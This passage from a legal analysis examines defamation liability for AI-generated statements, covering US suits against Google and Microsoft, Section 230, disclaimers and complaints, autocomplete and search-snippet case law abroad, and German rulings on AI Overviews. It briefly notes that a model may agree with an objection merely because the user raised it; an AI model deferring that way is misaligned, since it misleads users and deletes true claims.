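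Google disputed publication, arguing that Starbuck had not identified who received any of the statements. Starbuck relied partly on the chatbot's "admission" about 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that it was awkward to treat the chatbot as a habitual liar but believe it about this figure. Adams answered that accepting Google's point would mean inferring that the chatbot never told the truth, and inferences at this stage must favour the plaintiff. If the figure was correct, it was reasonable to infer that some of those users had received the statements in the lawsuit.

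Two strangers had also asked Starbuck about accusations they said came from Google's AI. Starbuck did not name them, and Adams did not yet require it, but Starbuck's lawyer accepted at the hearing that finding them would probably be a problem later. Google says Starbuck deliberately misused the tools to make them hallucinate, according to Reuters (Brittain, 2025). If discovery supports that and turns up no outside readers, the case could fail on the publication requirement, however shocking the statements are.

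Both sides accepted for this motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so the other main question was actual malice. Adams allowed several kinds of allegation to support it: Google had received notices, its tools allegedly fabricated sources, and a chatbot had allegedly admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. The chatbot's alleged admission should carry little weight at trial, because models' explanations of their own behavior are unreliable. The notices matter more, but neither side had given them to the court, so Adams did not know which falsehoods they listed. Adams found it enough that the notices might have listed all 22, and that the people responsible for the output might have read them and done nothing.

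Google also argued that its disclaimers showed that no reasonable reader would believe the answers and that it lacked malice. Adams would not decide either point, because Starbuck's complaint had not mentioned any disclaimer and there was no evidence of how it was worded, how prominent it was, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen it. *Walters* did not help Google, because the Georgia judge had ruled after discovery, with such evidence available. Delaware law also differs from Georgia's in that a plaintiff need not prove that the reader believed the statement, so evidence like Riehl's disbelief would not be enough to defeat a claim there.

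Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, should apply because it does not presume damage. Adams found that this made no difference, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury and Starbuck had described fearing that someone who believed the accusations might attack the family.

The opinion settles very little about AI, but it shows how easily a plaintiff can reach discovery in Delaware. Discovery itself puts pressure on a company because it is expensive and can expose internal emails about known errors. Claims Journal notes that two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in the state, so the same low bar could apply to many large companies.

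### Keene, Wolf River and Battle

James Keene is suing Google in federal court in Illinois, where the pleading standard is higher. Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. According to *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), on the litigation site Bot Mutiny, Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The overview cited a Wikipedia article that allegedly contained no such claim.

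In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go ahead. He treated Keene as a limited-purpose public figure who will have to prove actual malice. Google had argued that a notice about possible mistakes showed that its overviews were not statements of fact. Durkin found that the parties disagreed about whether such a notice had appeared, so the argument could not end the case at that stage.

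Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, 2026, and Google had not responded in the court record as of October 15. Keene now alleges that Google received complaints in May and June 2025 and privately apologised for an unknown error by its AI, yet an overview repeated the claim about a life sentence in June 2026. Another overview called Keene a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September 2026. The amount of damages requested is unclear, because the complaint gives $2.5 million on its first page and apparently $250 million further on.

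If Keene can prove the apology, it would be better evidence than anything yet public in Starbuck's case, because it suggests that someone at Google knew about a particular false claim. Repeating that claim a year later would look bad for Google. But Google could say that a complaint about the murder accusation didn't warn it about the "kingpin" claim, which is a separate accusation.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has the case closest to Tarnbeck's. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers began cancelling contracts in late 2024. Some told the company that Google had led them to believe Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The attorney general had sued other solar firms but never Wolf River. The company alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the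 accusation.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claim was false. Wolf River estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts, which have not yet ruled on whether Google is liable.

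Wolf River alleges almost everything that Walters lacked, including that its customers had no special knowledge and acted on what they read. *Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law's Application to AI Hallucinations*, in Today's General Counsel, predicts that Wolf River will have to prove only negligence because it seems to be a private company. It still has to prove that the overviews caused the cancellations and that Google failed to take reasonable care. In a letter to Google, it also claimed presumed damages. Under *Gertz*, it would have to prove actual malice to get those if a court decides that deceptive solar sales are a matter of public concern, which they probably are.

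Battle's suit against Microsoft, filed in July 2023, is the oldest of the three and will probably do the least to clarify the law. According to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*, Battle wants money and the permanent removal of the false information. In 2024 the federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration, a private process that seldom produces a public decision. A ruling on whether mixing up two people with similar names is negligent would have been useful, because the error is common and testable.

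### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

A developer could avoid defamation liability if it had immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 protects online services from liability for "information provided by another information content provider", so a person defamed in a Facebook post can generally sue the writer but not Facebook. American courts have also applied it to the snippets that search engines copy from other people's pages.

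Section 230 is difficult for AI developers to rely on because it covers only information provided by "another" content provider. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Courts have added that a service loses its immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. If a model writes that a court convicted Venn and no page contains that claim, the only obvious source is the developer's own system. Browning reasons this way, as does Eugene Volokh, a law professor whose 2023 article *Large Libel Models?* gave these disputes their nickname. Volokh discusses the Starbuck case in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), which also presents AI-generated content as unprotected by Section 230.

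The argument for immunity is that a model only answers a user's question by recombining what other people wrote. This argument has some force when the model repeats a source, but very little when it invents a crime. The user's leading question doesn't help much either, because the words "in part" allow two parties to be responsible for the same sentence.

Henderson and colleagues instead expected immunity to depend on how the system produced the words, with the strongest case for quotation and the weakest for invention. If Tarnbeck's chatbot quoted a false news report word for word and attributed it, the developer would have a fair claim to immunity. If the chatbot misread a report that called Venn a witness, the claim would be weaker because it introduced the error itself. A faithful paraphrase of a false report falls somewhere in between, and may be the most common case.

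The rule could also treat a developer and its business customers differently. A bank that puts another company's chatbot on its website can argue that the words came from "another" provider. That argument would be weaker if the bank's instructions had shaped the false answer.

Courts have said little about whether Section 230 protects AI companies from defamation claims over their models' output. OpenAI won *Walters* on other grounds, and Google did not raise Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case. The nearest ruling is in *Bouck*, an advertising case, where a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make the platform a creator of unlawful content. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge was only assuming the allegations to be true and that the decision does not bind other courts.

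Congress has not settled whether Section 230 immunity covers generative AI. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny immunity for claims involving it, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. For now, a developer would be unwise to count on immunity for statements its model made up.

### Whether a warning protects a developer after a complaint

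Most chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. This warning might change what a reasonable reader takes an answer to mean, or it might show that the developer took some care. If the warning means that nobody could reasonably read the answer as fact, there is no defamatory statement, regardless of what the developer knew. If it is only evidence of care, a developer that ignores a well-supported complaint can still be at fault.

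Google made the broader argument in Keene's case, telling the court in a January 2026 brief that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews convey facts (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). This position is odd because Google puts the overviews at the top of its search results, where people go to find facts. Browning objects that readers also know newspapers make mistakes, and this has never protected newspapers. Browning adds that AI companies advertise their models' high scores on the bar exam.

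A general warning also doesn't help the reader tell true claims from false ones. The same warning appears beside the true claim about Tarnbeck's fine and the false claim about Venn's conviction. Riehl had a more specific warning, because ChatGPT had answered that it could not open the document before claiming to summarise it. Warnings that specific may well change what a reasonable reader believes. But if a general warning had the same effect, it would excuse every falsehood a model produced, including one that the developer had planted on purpose. American courts are unlikely to accept that. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that a German court has already rejected the argument that users know to check AI answers.

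A warning is more useful to the developer as evidence of care. It shows some effort to prevent harm, and the Georgia judge counted it in OpenAI's favour. By giving a warning, the developer also admits that some answers will be false. But actual malice concerns a particular statement, and a developer that knows 4% of its model's answers are wrong may still not know that the model is wrong about Venn.

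A specific complaint can make a developer aware that its model is generating a particular false claim. Volokh argued in 2023 that a developer that learned this and did nothing could be liable for knowing or reckless falsehood. This argument fits ordinary defamation law, and it is the part of Starbuck's theory most likely to survive discovery. A complaint would also help a private plaintiff, because ignoring clear evidence of an error is a good example of negligence.

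Some complaints are stronger evidence than others, however. People often deny true accusations, and courts have long held that a bare denial does not prove that a publisher had serious doubts. A letter that only asserts Venn's innocence gives the developer a reason to investigate, while one that also includes the exact answer, the prompt and a certificate from the court gives it knowledge that the answer is false. Leaving the letter unopened is also risky, because in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) the Supreme Court treated deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice.

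The notice also has to reach the right people. Adams cited a rule that the state of mind must be "brought home" to whoever was responsible for the publication, but left open who that is when a model writes the words. Google objected that Starbuck had written to its lawyers, not its engineers. Adams was not persuaded that this mattered, because running an AI product is a team effort. If companies could escape liability by keeping their lawyers and engineers apart, they would have a strong incentive to do so.

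None of these rulings settles the hardest question, which is what the developer must do next. No fix can guarantee that a model will never repeat a claim, even if the model passes many tests afterwards. If a developer investigated promptly, applied a fix and tested it, it would be difficult to call that developer reckless because the claim came back once. A developer that apologised and changed nothing would be in a much weaker legal position. Keene's case may test this, because the alleged apology came more than a year before some of the statements in the amended complaint.

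Tarnbeck's letter puts the developer on notice of all three statements, but it doesn't give Tarnbeck a defamation claim over the statement about the fine, because that statement is true. The developer can correct the statement about the conviction and keep the one about the fine without adding to its liability for defamation, though it may still have to pay lawyers to defend that position.

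## How courts treated search autocomplete and search results

Years before ChatGPT appeared, people sued search engines over words that software had placed beside their names. Some of these cases reached a country's highest court, which no chatbot case has yet done. They concerned autocomplete (which suggests words as a user types a query), snippets (the short extracts under each search result) and links to other people's pages.

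Autocomplete works largely by counting past searches. Suppose a rumour spreads that Orla Venn committed fraud, and many people type "orla venn fraud" into a search engine to find out whether it is true. The software records that these words often appear together, so it suggests "orla venn fraud" to the next person who types "orla v". Nobody at the search company wrote the phrase or checked it. The count measures curiosity, so a search by someone who has heard a false rumour counts as much as one by someone who has read a court judgment. Clicking the suggestion runs the same query again, which may help keep it on the list.

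Courts disagreed about whether such a suggestion means that Venn has something to do with fraud or only that other people have searched for these words, which they have. Google (2009) launched the feature in German in April 2009 and recommended it for finding people as well as for avoiding typing errors. That makes it harder to argue that users should infer nothing about a person from a word suggested beside their name.

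### The German ruling of May 2013

In May 2010 the chairman of a German company that sold food supplements and cosmetics, identified in the judgment as R.S., typed his own name into Google. Google suggested adding "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). R.S. and the company sued, arguing that he had no connection to Scientology, that nobody had investigated him for fraud, and that no search result linked him to either word.

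Two Cologne courts ruled for Google. The appeal court reasoned that users learn from a suggestion only that other people have typed these words together, or that the words appear together on some linked page. Because that was true, the court reasoned, R.S. had to accept it.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), overturned that decision on 14 May 2013 in case VI ZR 269/12. The BGH reasoned in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013) that ordinary users expect the suggested words to have some real connection to the name, or at least think a connection possible, because Google designed the feature to be helpful and popular combinations often are. The court therefore read "R.S. Betrug" as stating a factual link between R.S. and fraud. The lower court had doubted that "fraud" was specific enough to mean anything, but the BGH answered that most readers would at least understand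 it as cheating someone in a morally reprehensible way.

The court also decided that this was Google's own statement. Users typed the queries, but Google's program analysed them, joined the words and offered the result to other people. Google therefore could not rely on the hosting exemption, the EU rule that a service storing users' content is not liable for it until it learns the content is illegal. WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, a summary in a Stanford database, explains that Google counted as a creator of content because it had created new data from its users' behaviour.

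Google was still not liable for every harmful suggestion. R.S. and the company relied on the personality right, which in German law protects a person's reputation and, more narrowly, a company's. Judges have to weigh this right against other interests, in this case Google's freedom of expression and freedom to do business. The balance favoured R.S. because the implied statement was false, at least on the facts the BGH had to assume at that stage. The judges saw nothing wrong in building the software, which was not aimed at anyone, so Google could be at fault only for failing to prevent the harm.

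Checking every suggestion in advance would have made the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. The judges thought a filter might work for a category such as child sexual abuse material but could not catch every attack on a reputation. Google's duty to check therefore began when it learned of a violation, and it then also had to prevent such violations in future.

Some German lawyers found it inconsistent that the BGH took the notice requirement from cases about blog hosts, which store other people's words, and applied it to words it had just called Google's own. The criticism has some force, but a company can make millions of automatic statements of its own without being able to read them all.

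The BGH sent the case back to Cologne, where the appeal court decided it in April 2014. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Google had replied to the original complaint that suggestions were automatic and that it could not meet individual requests to change them. The court found that this reply was enough to justify an injunction for "Scientology". Google had removed "Betrug" quickly, so R.S. and the company got no injunction for that word. They also received no compensation, because the judges did not consider Google seriously at fault.

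### How the Wulff dispute ended

The best-known autocomplete case never produced a ruling against Google. In September 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of former German president Christian Wulff, sued in Hamburg because Google completed her name with words such as "escort" and "prostitute". iTnews' *Google sued in Germany over defamatory search results* reports that Google refused to remove the suggestions because an algorithm had produced them. The magazine Der Spiegel accused Google of double standards because it blocked terms when powerful companies lobbied for it.

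The most credible accounts of how Wulff's case against Google ended are German newspaper reports from January 2015, because they are specific and date from the time of the settlement. They say that Google had deleted the suggestions, 43 in all, and that the two sides had settled. Binns and Edwards write that the court found Google liable for infringing Wulff's personality right, but the news report they cite dates from September 2012, when she had only just sued. *Autocomplete Defamation Case Study Bettina Wulff*, by the law firm Kelly / Warner, calls the outcome unclear. According to Dispute Resolution Germany, the Hamburg case was on hold in May 2013 to await the BGH's decision.

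Wulff's success was also limited. The Berlin newspaper taz reported that a separate effort to remove search results had affected only eight of about 3,000. Many people had first learned of the suggestions from the publicity.

### France, Italy, Australia and Hong Kong

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, reached the opposite conclusion from the BGH five weeks later, in a case about an insurer whose name Google had completed with "crook". *Wulff vs. Google* (Lichtenberg, 2012) mentions an earlier French ruling against Google over this suggestion. The Cour de cassation quashed that ruling on 19 June 2013, reasoning that the process was automatic and its results random, so Google had not intended to make any statement. The BGH's approach, which was to ask what readers would understand, is more convincing because the insurer's reputation suffers just as much whether or not Google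 meant to make a statement.

French courts had already disagreed with each other. In 2010 a Paris court ordered Google to stop suggesting words such as "rapist" and "satanist" beside the name of a man who was appealing a conviction for corruption of a minor. Website Boosting's *Rufmord 2.0* (2012), a survey by a German lawyer, describes a French training centre that lost its case but won on appeal. In Italy, a Milan court ordered Google in 2011 to remove the Italian words for "fraud" and "conman" from suggestions about a businessman, but Google won another case in March 2013.

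In Australia, anyone who intentionally helps to communicate a defamatory statement is a publisher of it, however small their part. That rule helped Michael Trkulja, a Melbourne man who was shot in 2004. Search results linked him to the city's criminal underworld, although he was a victim of crime. In 2012 he won $200,000 from Google and $225,000 from Yahoo, according to *Case Law, Australia, Trkulja v Google LLC, The return of Trkulja* (Castelan, 2018). The jury excused Google for the period before it received a complaint about the images, but not afterwards.

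Trkulja wrote to Google again in December 2012. By then the suggestions for his name included "michael trkulja criminal" and "michael trkulja underworld". Google blocked some suggestions on its Australian site without admitting liability. But it declined to remove the images that other searches produced, and Trkulja sued again.

In 2016 an appeal court in the state of Victoria dismissed this suit before trial. The judges thought any user would realise that a machine had compiled the results. A search for photographs of Melbourne's criminal underworld had also returned pictures of Marlon Brando and a tram, so they reasoned that users would not assume everyone pictured was a criminal.

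The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, reversed that decision in *Trkulja v Google LLC* (2018). It held that an ordinary reader looks at a page casually, is prone to loose thinking, and does not stop to analyse how a search engine works. Such a reader might well conclude from at least some of the results that Trkulja was associated with criminals. The judges also thought it "strongly arguable" that Google had published the results, but would not decide the point without evidence about how its system worked.

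That ruling only allowed Trkulja's case to continue. LSJ's *Googling defamation law* notes that the court did not decide whether a search engine is always a publisher. A University of Melbourne summary highlights the judges' remark that liability may depend more on innocent dissemination, a defence for distributors who neither knew nor should have known they were passing on something defamatory. Under both that defence and the BGH's rule, much depends on when the operator learned of the problem.

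The Hong Kong entertainment tycoon Albert Yeung sued Google for completing his name with "triad", a term for Chinese organised crime groups, and refusing to remove the suggestion. Judge Marlene Ng of the Hong Kong High Court let the case proceed in August 2014. In a later decision, *Dr Yeung, Sau Shing Albert v Google Inc* (2014), she explained that Google was arguably a publisher of the suggestions because its software ranked old queries, combined them with material from the web and turned them into a few keywords, rather than simply passing the queries on. Google's lawyer objected that this penalised the company for its success in improving search.

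Google also objected that the only proven readers were people Yeung had asked to run the searches. Ng thought a court could infer a wider audience because people commonly search for famous names like Yeung's. An Australian judge had just stopped a similar case, *Bleyer v Google* (2014), in which the plaintiff could identify only three readers and gave no reason to expect more. Under that approach, Venn would have a harder time than a celebrity unless search logs showed that homeowners had seen the suggestion.

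Yeung only had to show that his case was arguable, and Judge Ng then gave Google permission to appeal because judges in different countries disagreed so much. Her decisions are therefore weaker authority than the decision of the BGH, Germany's highest civil court.

### Snippets and links

Search snippets are closer than autocomplete to what a chatbot writes, because they describe a page. In the English case *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), searches for a training company's trading names produced snippets containing the word "scam". Mr Justice Eady ruled that Google was not a publisher of these words, even after the company complained. Binns and Edwards explain that his main reason was automation, since no person reviewed a snippet before it appeared. He also accepted that Google could block a particular web address but could not easily stop the same words from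 appearing in another snippet.

An American plaintiff, Colin O'Kroley, lost because Section 230 protected Google. In 2012 he searched for his own name and found a snippet that ran the phrase "indecency with a child" into the title of his own lawsuit. The libel was in the juxtaposition, which Google's software created by joining text from two separate cases on a page of legal summaries. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* in 2016. It held that Google did not lose its immunity by making automated edits, such as removing spaces, or by leaving the snippet up after O'Kroley complained.

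The ruling helps AI developers less than it appears to, because every word of the snippet came from someone else's page, unlike a sentence that a model composed.

Links are the easiest for an operator to defend, because the user must click to reach the words and another publisher wrote them. George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer who had represented gangland figures, won $40,000 at trial because Google had kept a link to an article about him after he complained. Australia's highest court, the High Court, overturned the award in *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022). Two of the majority judges wrote that the link had "merely facilitated access" to the article, according to Chambers' *High Court rules Google is not a publisher in defamation case*. The decision is compatible with the *Trkulja* ruling, because Trkulja complained about what Google itself displayed.

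German courts also protect links more than suggestions, but by limiting the search engine's duty to act. *Google liable if aware of breaches of the law* (Beckendorf, 2016) describes a 2015 Cologne case about a married couple insulted in an internet forum. The court held that Google could be liable if it knew of unlawful content on a linked page and failed to block access from its results.

The BGH set a stricter test on 27 February 2018, in case VI ZR 489/16, which also concerned insults in a forum. A search engine has to act on a complaint about a linked page only if the complaint points to an obvious violation that is clear at first sight. The judges' examples included incitement to violence, a final court judgment against the author, and an obvious case of mistaken identity. They reasoned that a search engine normally has no contact with the author, so it can't easily hear the other side.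 They added that a general duty to check pages would threaten search engines, without which few people could find anything on the web. A Munich court used the contrast between the 2013 and 2018 rulings in a 2026 decision about AI Overviews.

Venn's denial alone would probably not oblige a search engine to remove a link to an article that calls Venn a fraudster, but court records showing that the article describes a different Orla Venn probably would. Venn would need less evidence to get the suggestion "orla venn fraud" removed under the 2013 ruling, because the search engine made that connection itself and does not need to hear from an outside author.

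### Whether automation excuses the operator

The argument from automation is that nobody at the company intended the words and that nobody could have prevented them. In *Bleyer*, the Australian judge accepted the first claim, at least for the period before a complaint, because people had created the algorithm but had no further part in its results. A Canadian court followed *Metropolitan* in 2015.

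The contrary view is that the company intends what its system does. In the 2012 Trkulja case, the judge said that search engines operate "precisely as intended by those who own them". Primerus, a network of law firms, gives similar reasoning in its summary of the August 2014 Yeung ruling. Google designed the algorithms and kept revising them, so it arguably intended to publish whatever they produced. Binns and Edwards call the older view the "automation fallacy". They note that in a later English case, *Tamiz v Google*, the Court of Appeal held that Google could become a publisher of posts on its automated blogging service once it had notice of them.

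A company that designs and profits from a system that completes people's names can't reasonably deny that the results are its own words. But because the system is automated, the company may not know about a particular result, and it is unfair to blame it for failing to correct an error it had no reason to know about. The BGH's 2013 ruling and the defence of innocent dissemination both allow for this without excusing a company that ignores a complaint.

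Whether anyone could have prevented the words depends on the technology. The suggestions about R.S. had disappeared by the time an interim court order reached Google's German representative, about two weeks after the court issued it. Trkulja waited about six weeks for Google to block some of the suggestions about him. According to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong tycoon can sue Google over 'autocomplete' search suggestions, court rules*, Google was still warning in August 2014 that having to police suggestions could compromise "the entire basis of the internet", although it had been deleting them on request in Germany for more than a year. Ng noted that Google was also processing large numbers of delisting requests in Europe, and took this as a sign that it might be able to block more.

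Eady's point that a search engine has no button to stop words from reappearing applies better to language models than to autocomplete. An autocomplete suggestion is a short string of words that an operator can add to a blocklist. A language model can repeat the claim about Venn's conviction in many different wordings, and blocking one won't block the others.

### What search engines changed

Google was editing autocomplete before any of these courts required it. It had blocked terms associated with piracy, such as "torrent". It had also blocked the word "bisexual" and later allowed it again, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Defamation Case Attacks Google Autocomplete Results*. This editing made it harder to argue that suggestions were a neutral record of what people searched for. Techdirt predicted in *Google's Autocomplete Dilemma* (2012) that every concession would encourage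 the next complainant. If Google blocked suggestions for film studios, it would struggle to refuse people who alleged defamation, and then people who objected to parodies or unflattering news.

The BGH's ruling increased that pressure in Germany. *Google deletes terms from the autocomplete function* (Lampmann, 2013) reported that within weeks of the ruling, Google was deleting suggestions at the request of a Cologne law firm. Google later set up an online form for such complaints. German commentators worried that the company would delete whatever people complained about, because investigating costs money and leaving a suggestion up creates legal risk. They were thinking of hard cases, such as a suspect in a real fraud investigation or a fraud victim whose name people search for together with the crime.

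Google eventually adopted a general rule against completing a person's name with offensive or disparaging terms. It explained the rule in June 2016, after a widely shared video accused it of hiding unflattering suggestions about Hillary Clinton. In 2017 it added a link that lets users report a suggestion. For the 2020 US election it began removing suggestions that could be read as claims for or against a candidate or party.

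The 2016 rule applies whether or not the suggestion is true. A director with a real fraud conviction benefits from it as much as Venn does, and Google doesn't have to investigate either of them. That may be a reasonable trade-off for autocomplete, because a user can still type the whole query and read the pages that come up. If a chatbot followed the same rule, a homeowner who asked directly about a director's record would not learn about a real conviction from the answer.

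## Liability for model statements in Europe and the Commonwealth

German courts have gone furthest in deciding whether the existing rules for search engines apply to text that a model composes. In the leading judgment so far, LG München I ruled against Google on 28 May 2026 in a case about two of its AI Overviews (26 O 869/26).

### The Munich judgment

The claimants were a publishing house with 12 imprints and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When people typed the name of the house's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). On 20 and 26 January the overview for that search opened with "Yes" and went on to describe dishonest business practices. Together, the two texts accused the publishers of luring customers into subscription traps, billing them based on phone calls that never took place, and changing names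 to make themselves hard to trace. They also linked the publishers to unrelated firms. Both cited a law firm's warning about someone else, which did not mention the publishers.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers complained to Google by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a text similar in its main points. Google asked for more information two weeks later.

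The court issued an interim injunction, a provisional order to stop. It can fine Google up to €250,000 for each breach and can also order its managers detained for up to six months.

German law allows such an order against anyone who causes an unlawful interference, regardless of fault. The conditions are stricter if the defendant only contributed to someone else's interference, and the BGH treated search engines as contributors of this kind in its 2018 ruling on links. So the main question in Munich was whose statement the overview was.

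The judges decided that the overview was Google's own statement. It answered the query in its own words, under headings that no source had used, and added advice for supposed victims. Above all, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the connection to the other firms. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The BGH's reasons for treating search engines leniently also applied poorly to overviews. A search engine can't investigate what a stranger wrote in a forum, but Google could compare its overview with the linked pages without contacting anybody. People don't need overviews to use the web, because the links already make it searchable. The judges also saw a gap in the law. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims that those websites had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations,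 nobody would be liable for a falsehood that took some work to detect.

The BGH's 2013 autocomplete ruling was harder to distinguish, because the BGH had also treated those words as Google's own, yet required a complaint before Google had to act. The Munich judges reasoned that an overview gives an answer, while a suggestion only proposes a question. That is true, but Google can't read every overview in advance any more than it can read every suggestion. The judges left open whether the duty to check begins only with a complaint, since the publishers had complained twice. The judgment is therefore weak authority for liability over a falsehood nobody has reported. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that the duty to check after a complaint, even when the violation is not obvious, may matter more to search companies than authorship.

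The hosting exemption, now part of the EU's Digital Services Act, did not apply because the words were Google's. It covers only what users provide, and no user had provided the claim about subscription traps. The Act also leaves national courts free to order a service to end an infringement, the judges noted, so a developer that did qualify for the exemption could still face an injunction.

Google argued at the hearing that users can open the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges held that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it. German press law already applies this rule to headlines, because many people read only the front page. The overview read as a complete answer and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed if users had to check every link.

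Google also objected that the offending text had disappeared. The objection failed because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition, and no amount of testing could rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again. The order itself does not require fault, but German courts impose fines for breaching it only when the defendant is to blame for the breach.

### What the judgment means for true but unwelcome claims

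The judges repeated the rule that people and companies must usually put up with true statements, however damaging, so Tarnbeck could not stop a chatbot from mentioning its fine.

Claims about service are at greater risk. Google produced reviews and forum posts in which customers complained about subscriptions they had paid for and not received, unjustified payment reminders and unhelpful staff. But the overview's claims were damaging statements of fact, so Google had to prove them, and the judges held that posts by unknown reviewers were not enough. The injunction therefore also covers the claims that the publishers demand money from customers who have already paid, don't unlock digital content and ignore phone calls and letters, though some of that may have happened to some customers. The judges pointed out that the overview had put the complaints into its own words, so a sentence that attributed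 them to particular reviewers would probably have been easier to defend.

The judges treated the overview's headline claim, that the shop was known for dubious practices, as an opinion. German law protects opinions strongly, even unreasonable ones, but this one rested mainly on the false link to other firms. The judges also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it did not express anyone's conviction. If other courts adopt that reasoning, a chatbot's statement that Tarnbeck's service is poor will have less protection than the same statement from a customer.

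Two of the publishers' claims failed. The first was about an overview that linked them to a debt collection company. The judges did not consider the link damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, and the publishers had not proved it false. The second concerned a sentence about selling subscriptions and collecting debts in a dubious way, which appeared in neither overview. Readers might have inferred this, but a court can't ban an inference that readers make themselves unless the text leads them unavoidably to a factual claim. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs.

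Google wanted any order confined to Germany, and the judges refused, because other EU countries recognise such judgments.

On 11 June, Google said the decision was "not yet final" and repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). A day later, Connor reported that the company would appeal (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026). No appeal ruling seems to have followed by mid-October. The appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court and end there, because German procedure does not let appeals over interim injunctions reach the Federal Court of Justice (BGH).

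### Other German rulings

A court in Aachen was the first to follow Munich. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a German lawyer's account, describes a hospital consultant and professor who learned from a colleague on 28 August 2026 what Google's AI Mode produced about him. AI Mode is a part of Google Search in which a model writes longer answers. A search for his name and the German word for a suspension from duties produced text attributing to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. He wrote to Google the same day. Google replied that it would take no action, and it kept to that position after receiving a lawyer's letter. On 24 September the court banned three versions of the text.

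The Aachen judges thought that Google could easily have checked the complaint by putting the professor's objections to its own AI, and that it would then have found the statements to be false. This is a poor test because a model may agree with an objection just because the user made it, and a developer that relied on its model's agreement would also delete true claims whenever someone denied them. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich judges proposed, is much safer. The Aachen court also had a sworn statement from the professor and knew for itself that the criminal trial had concerned someone else.

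Eight months before the Munich judgment, LG Hamburg (2025) dealt with a post by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had claimed on X that the campaign group Campact received government money. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, the group does not even have the tax privileges of a charity. On 23 September 2025 the court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the court had jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association. Grok posts publicly under its own account name, so Campact did not have to argue, as Starbuck and Walters did, about who had read the words and whether a reader believed them.

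A business that only uses someone else's model can also be liable. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, sued a clinic whose website chatbot had given the clinic's directors specialist medical titles they did not hold. The clinic called this a regrettable technical oversight and took countermeasures, but would not sign an undertaking. This appears to be the case that the higher regional court in Hamm decided on 12 May 2026. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* reports that the Hamm court relied on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the BGH. An appeal may lead to Germany's first supreme court ruling on generated text, though the case concerns advertising rather than reputation.

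Companies have also tried competition law against Google. A group of plastic surgeons sued in Frankfurt over an AI overview about penis enlargement. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit* reports that they lost on 10 September 2025 because the text, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false". However, the judges thought a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, given Google's dominance in search. This argument would pose little risk to a smaller developer without that dominance.

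Vetrugno sees the German rulings as converging but omits a contrary one. Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected an application by a perfume company whose brand names appeared next to cheap imitations in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The company had to show that Google was using the trademarks in its own commercial communication. The court held that an attentive user sees an overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content. It also found that Google does not control the text's content, because that depends on what others have published.

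The two judgments are partly compatible. The issue in trademark law is whether Google was using the names to promote its own business, which is separate from who is responsible for a false statement. Nobody in the Berlin case alleged that the model had invented anything, and the perfume company expressly did not rely on Google's failure to act after a complaint. A court could therefore treat a faithful summary as other people's content and an invented claim as Google's. But the Munich judges also held Google responsible for claims it had drawn from reviews, and the two courts plainly disagree about how much influence Google has.

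Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, partly because holding companies fully responsible for every generated answer could encourage them to remove too much. That danger is real, but the Berlin view of Google's influence is hard to accept because Google chooses the model, writes its instructions and designs the system that selects the pages.

### English law

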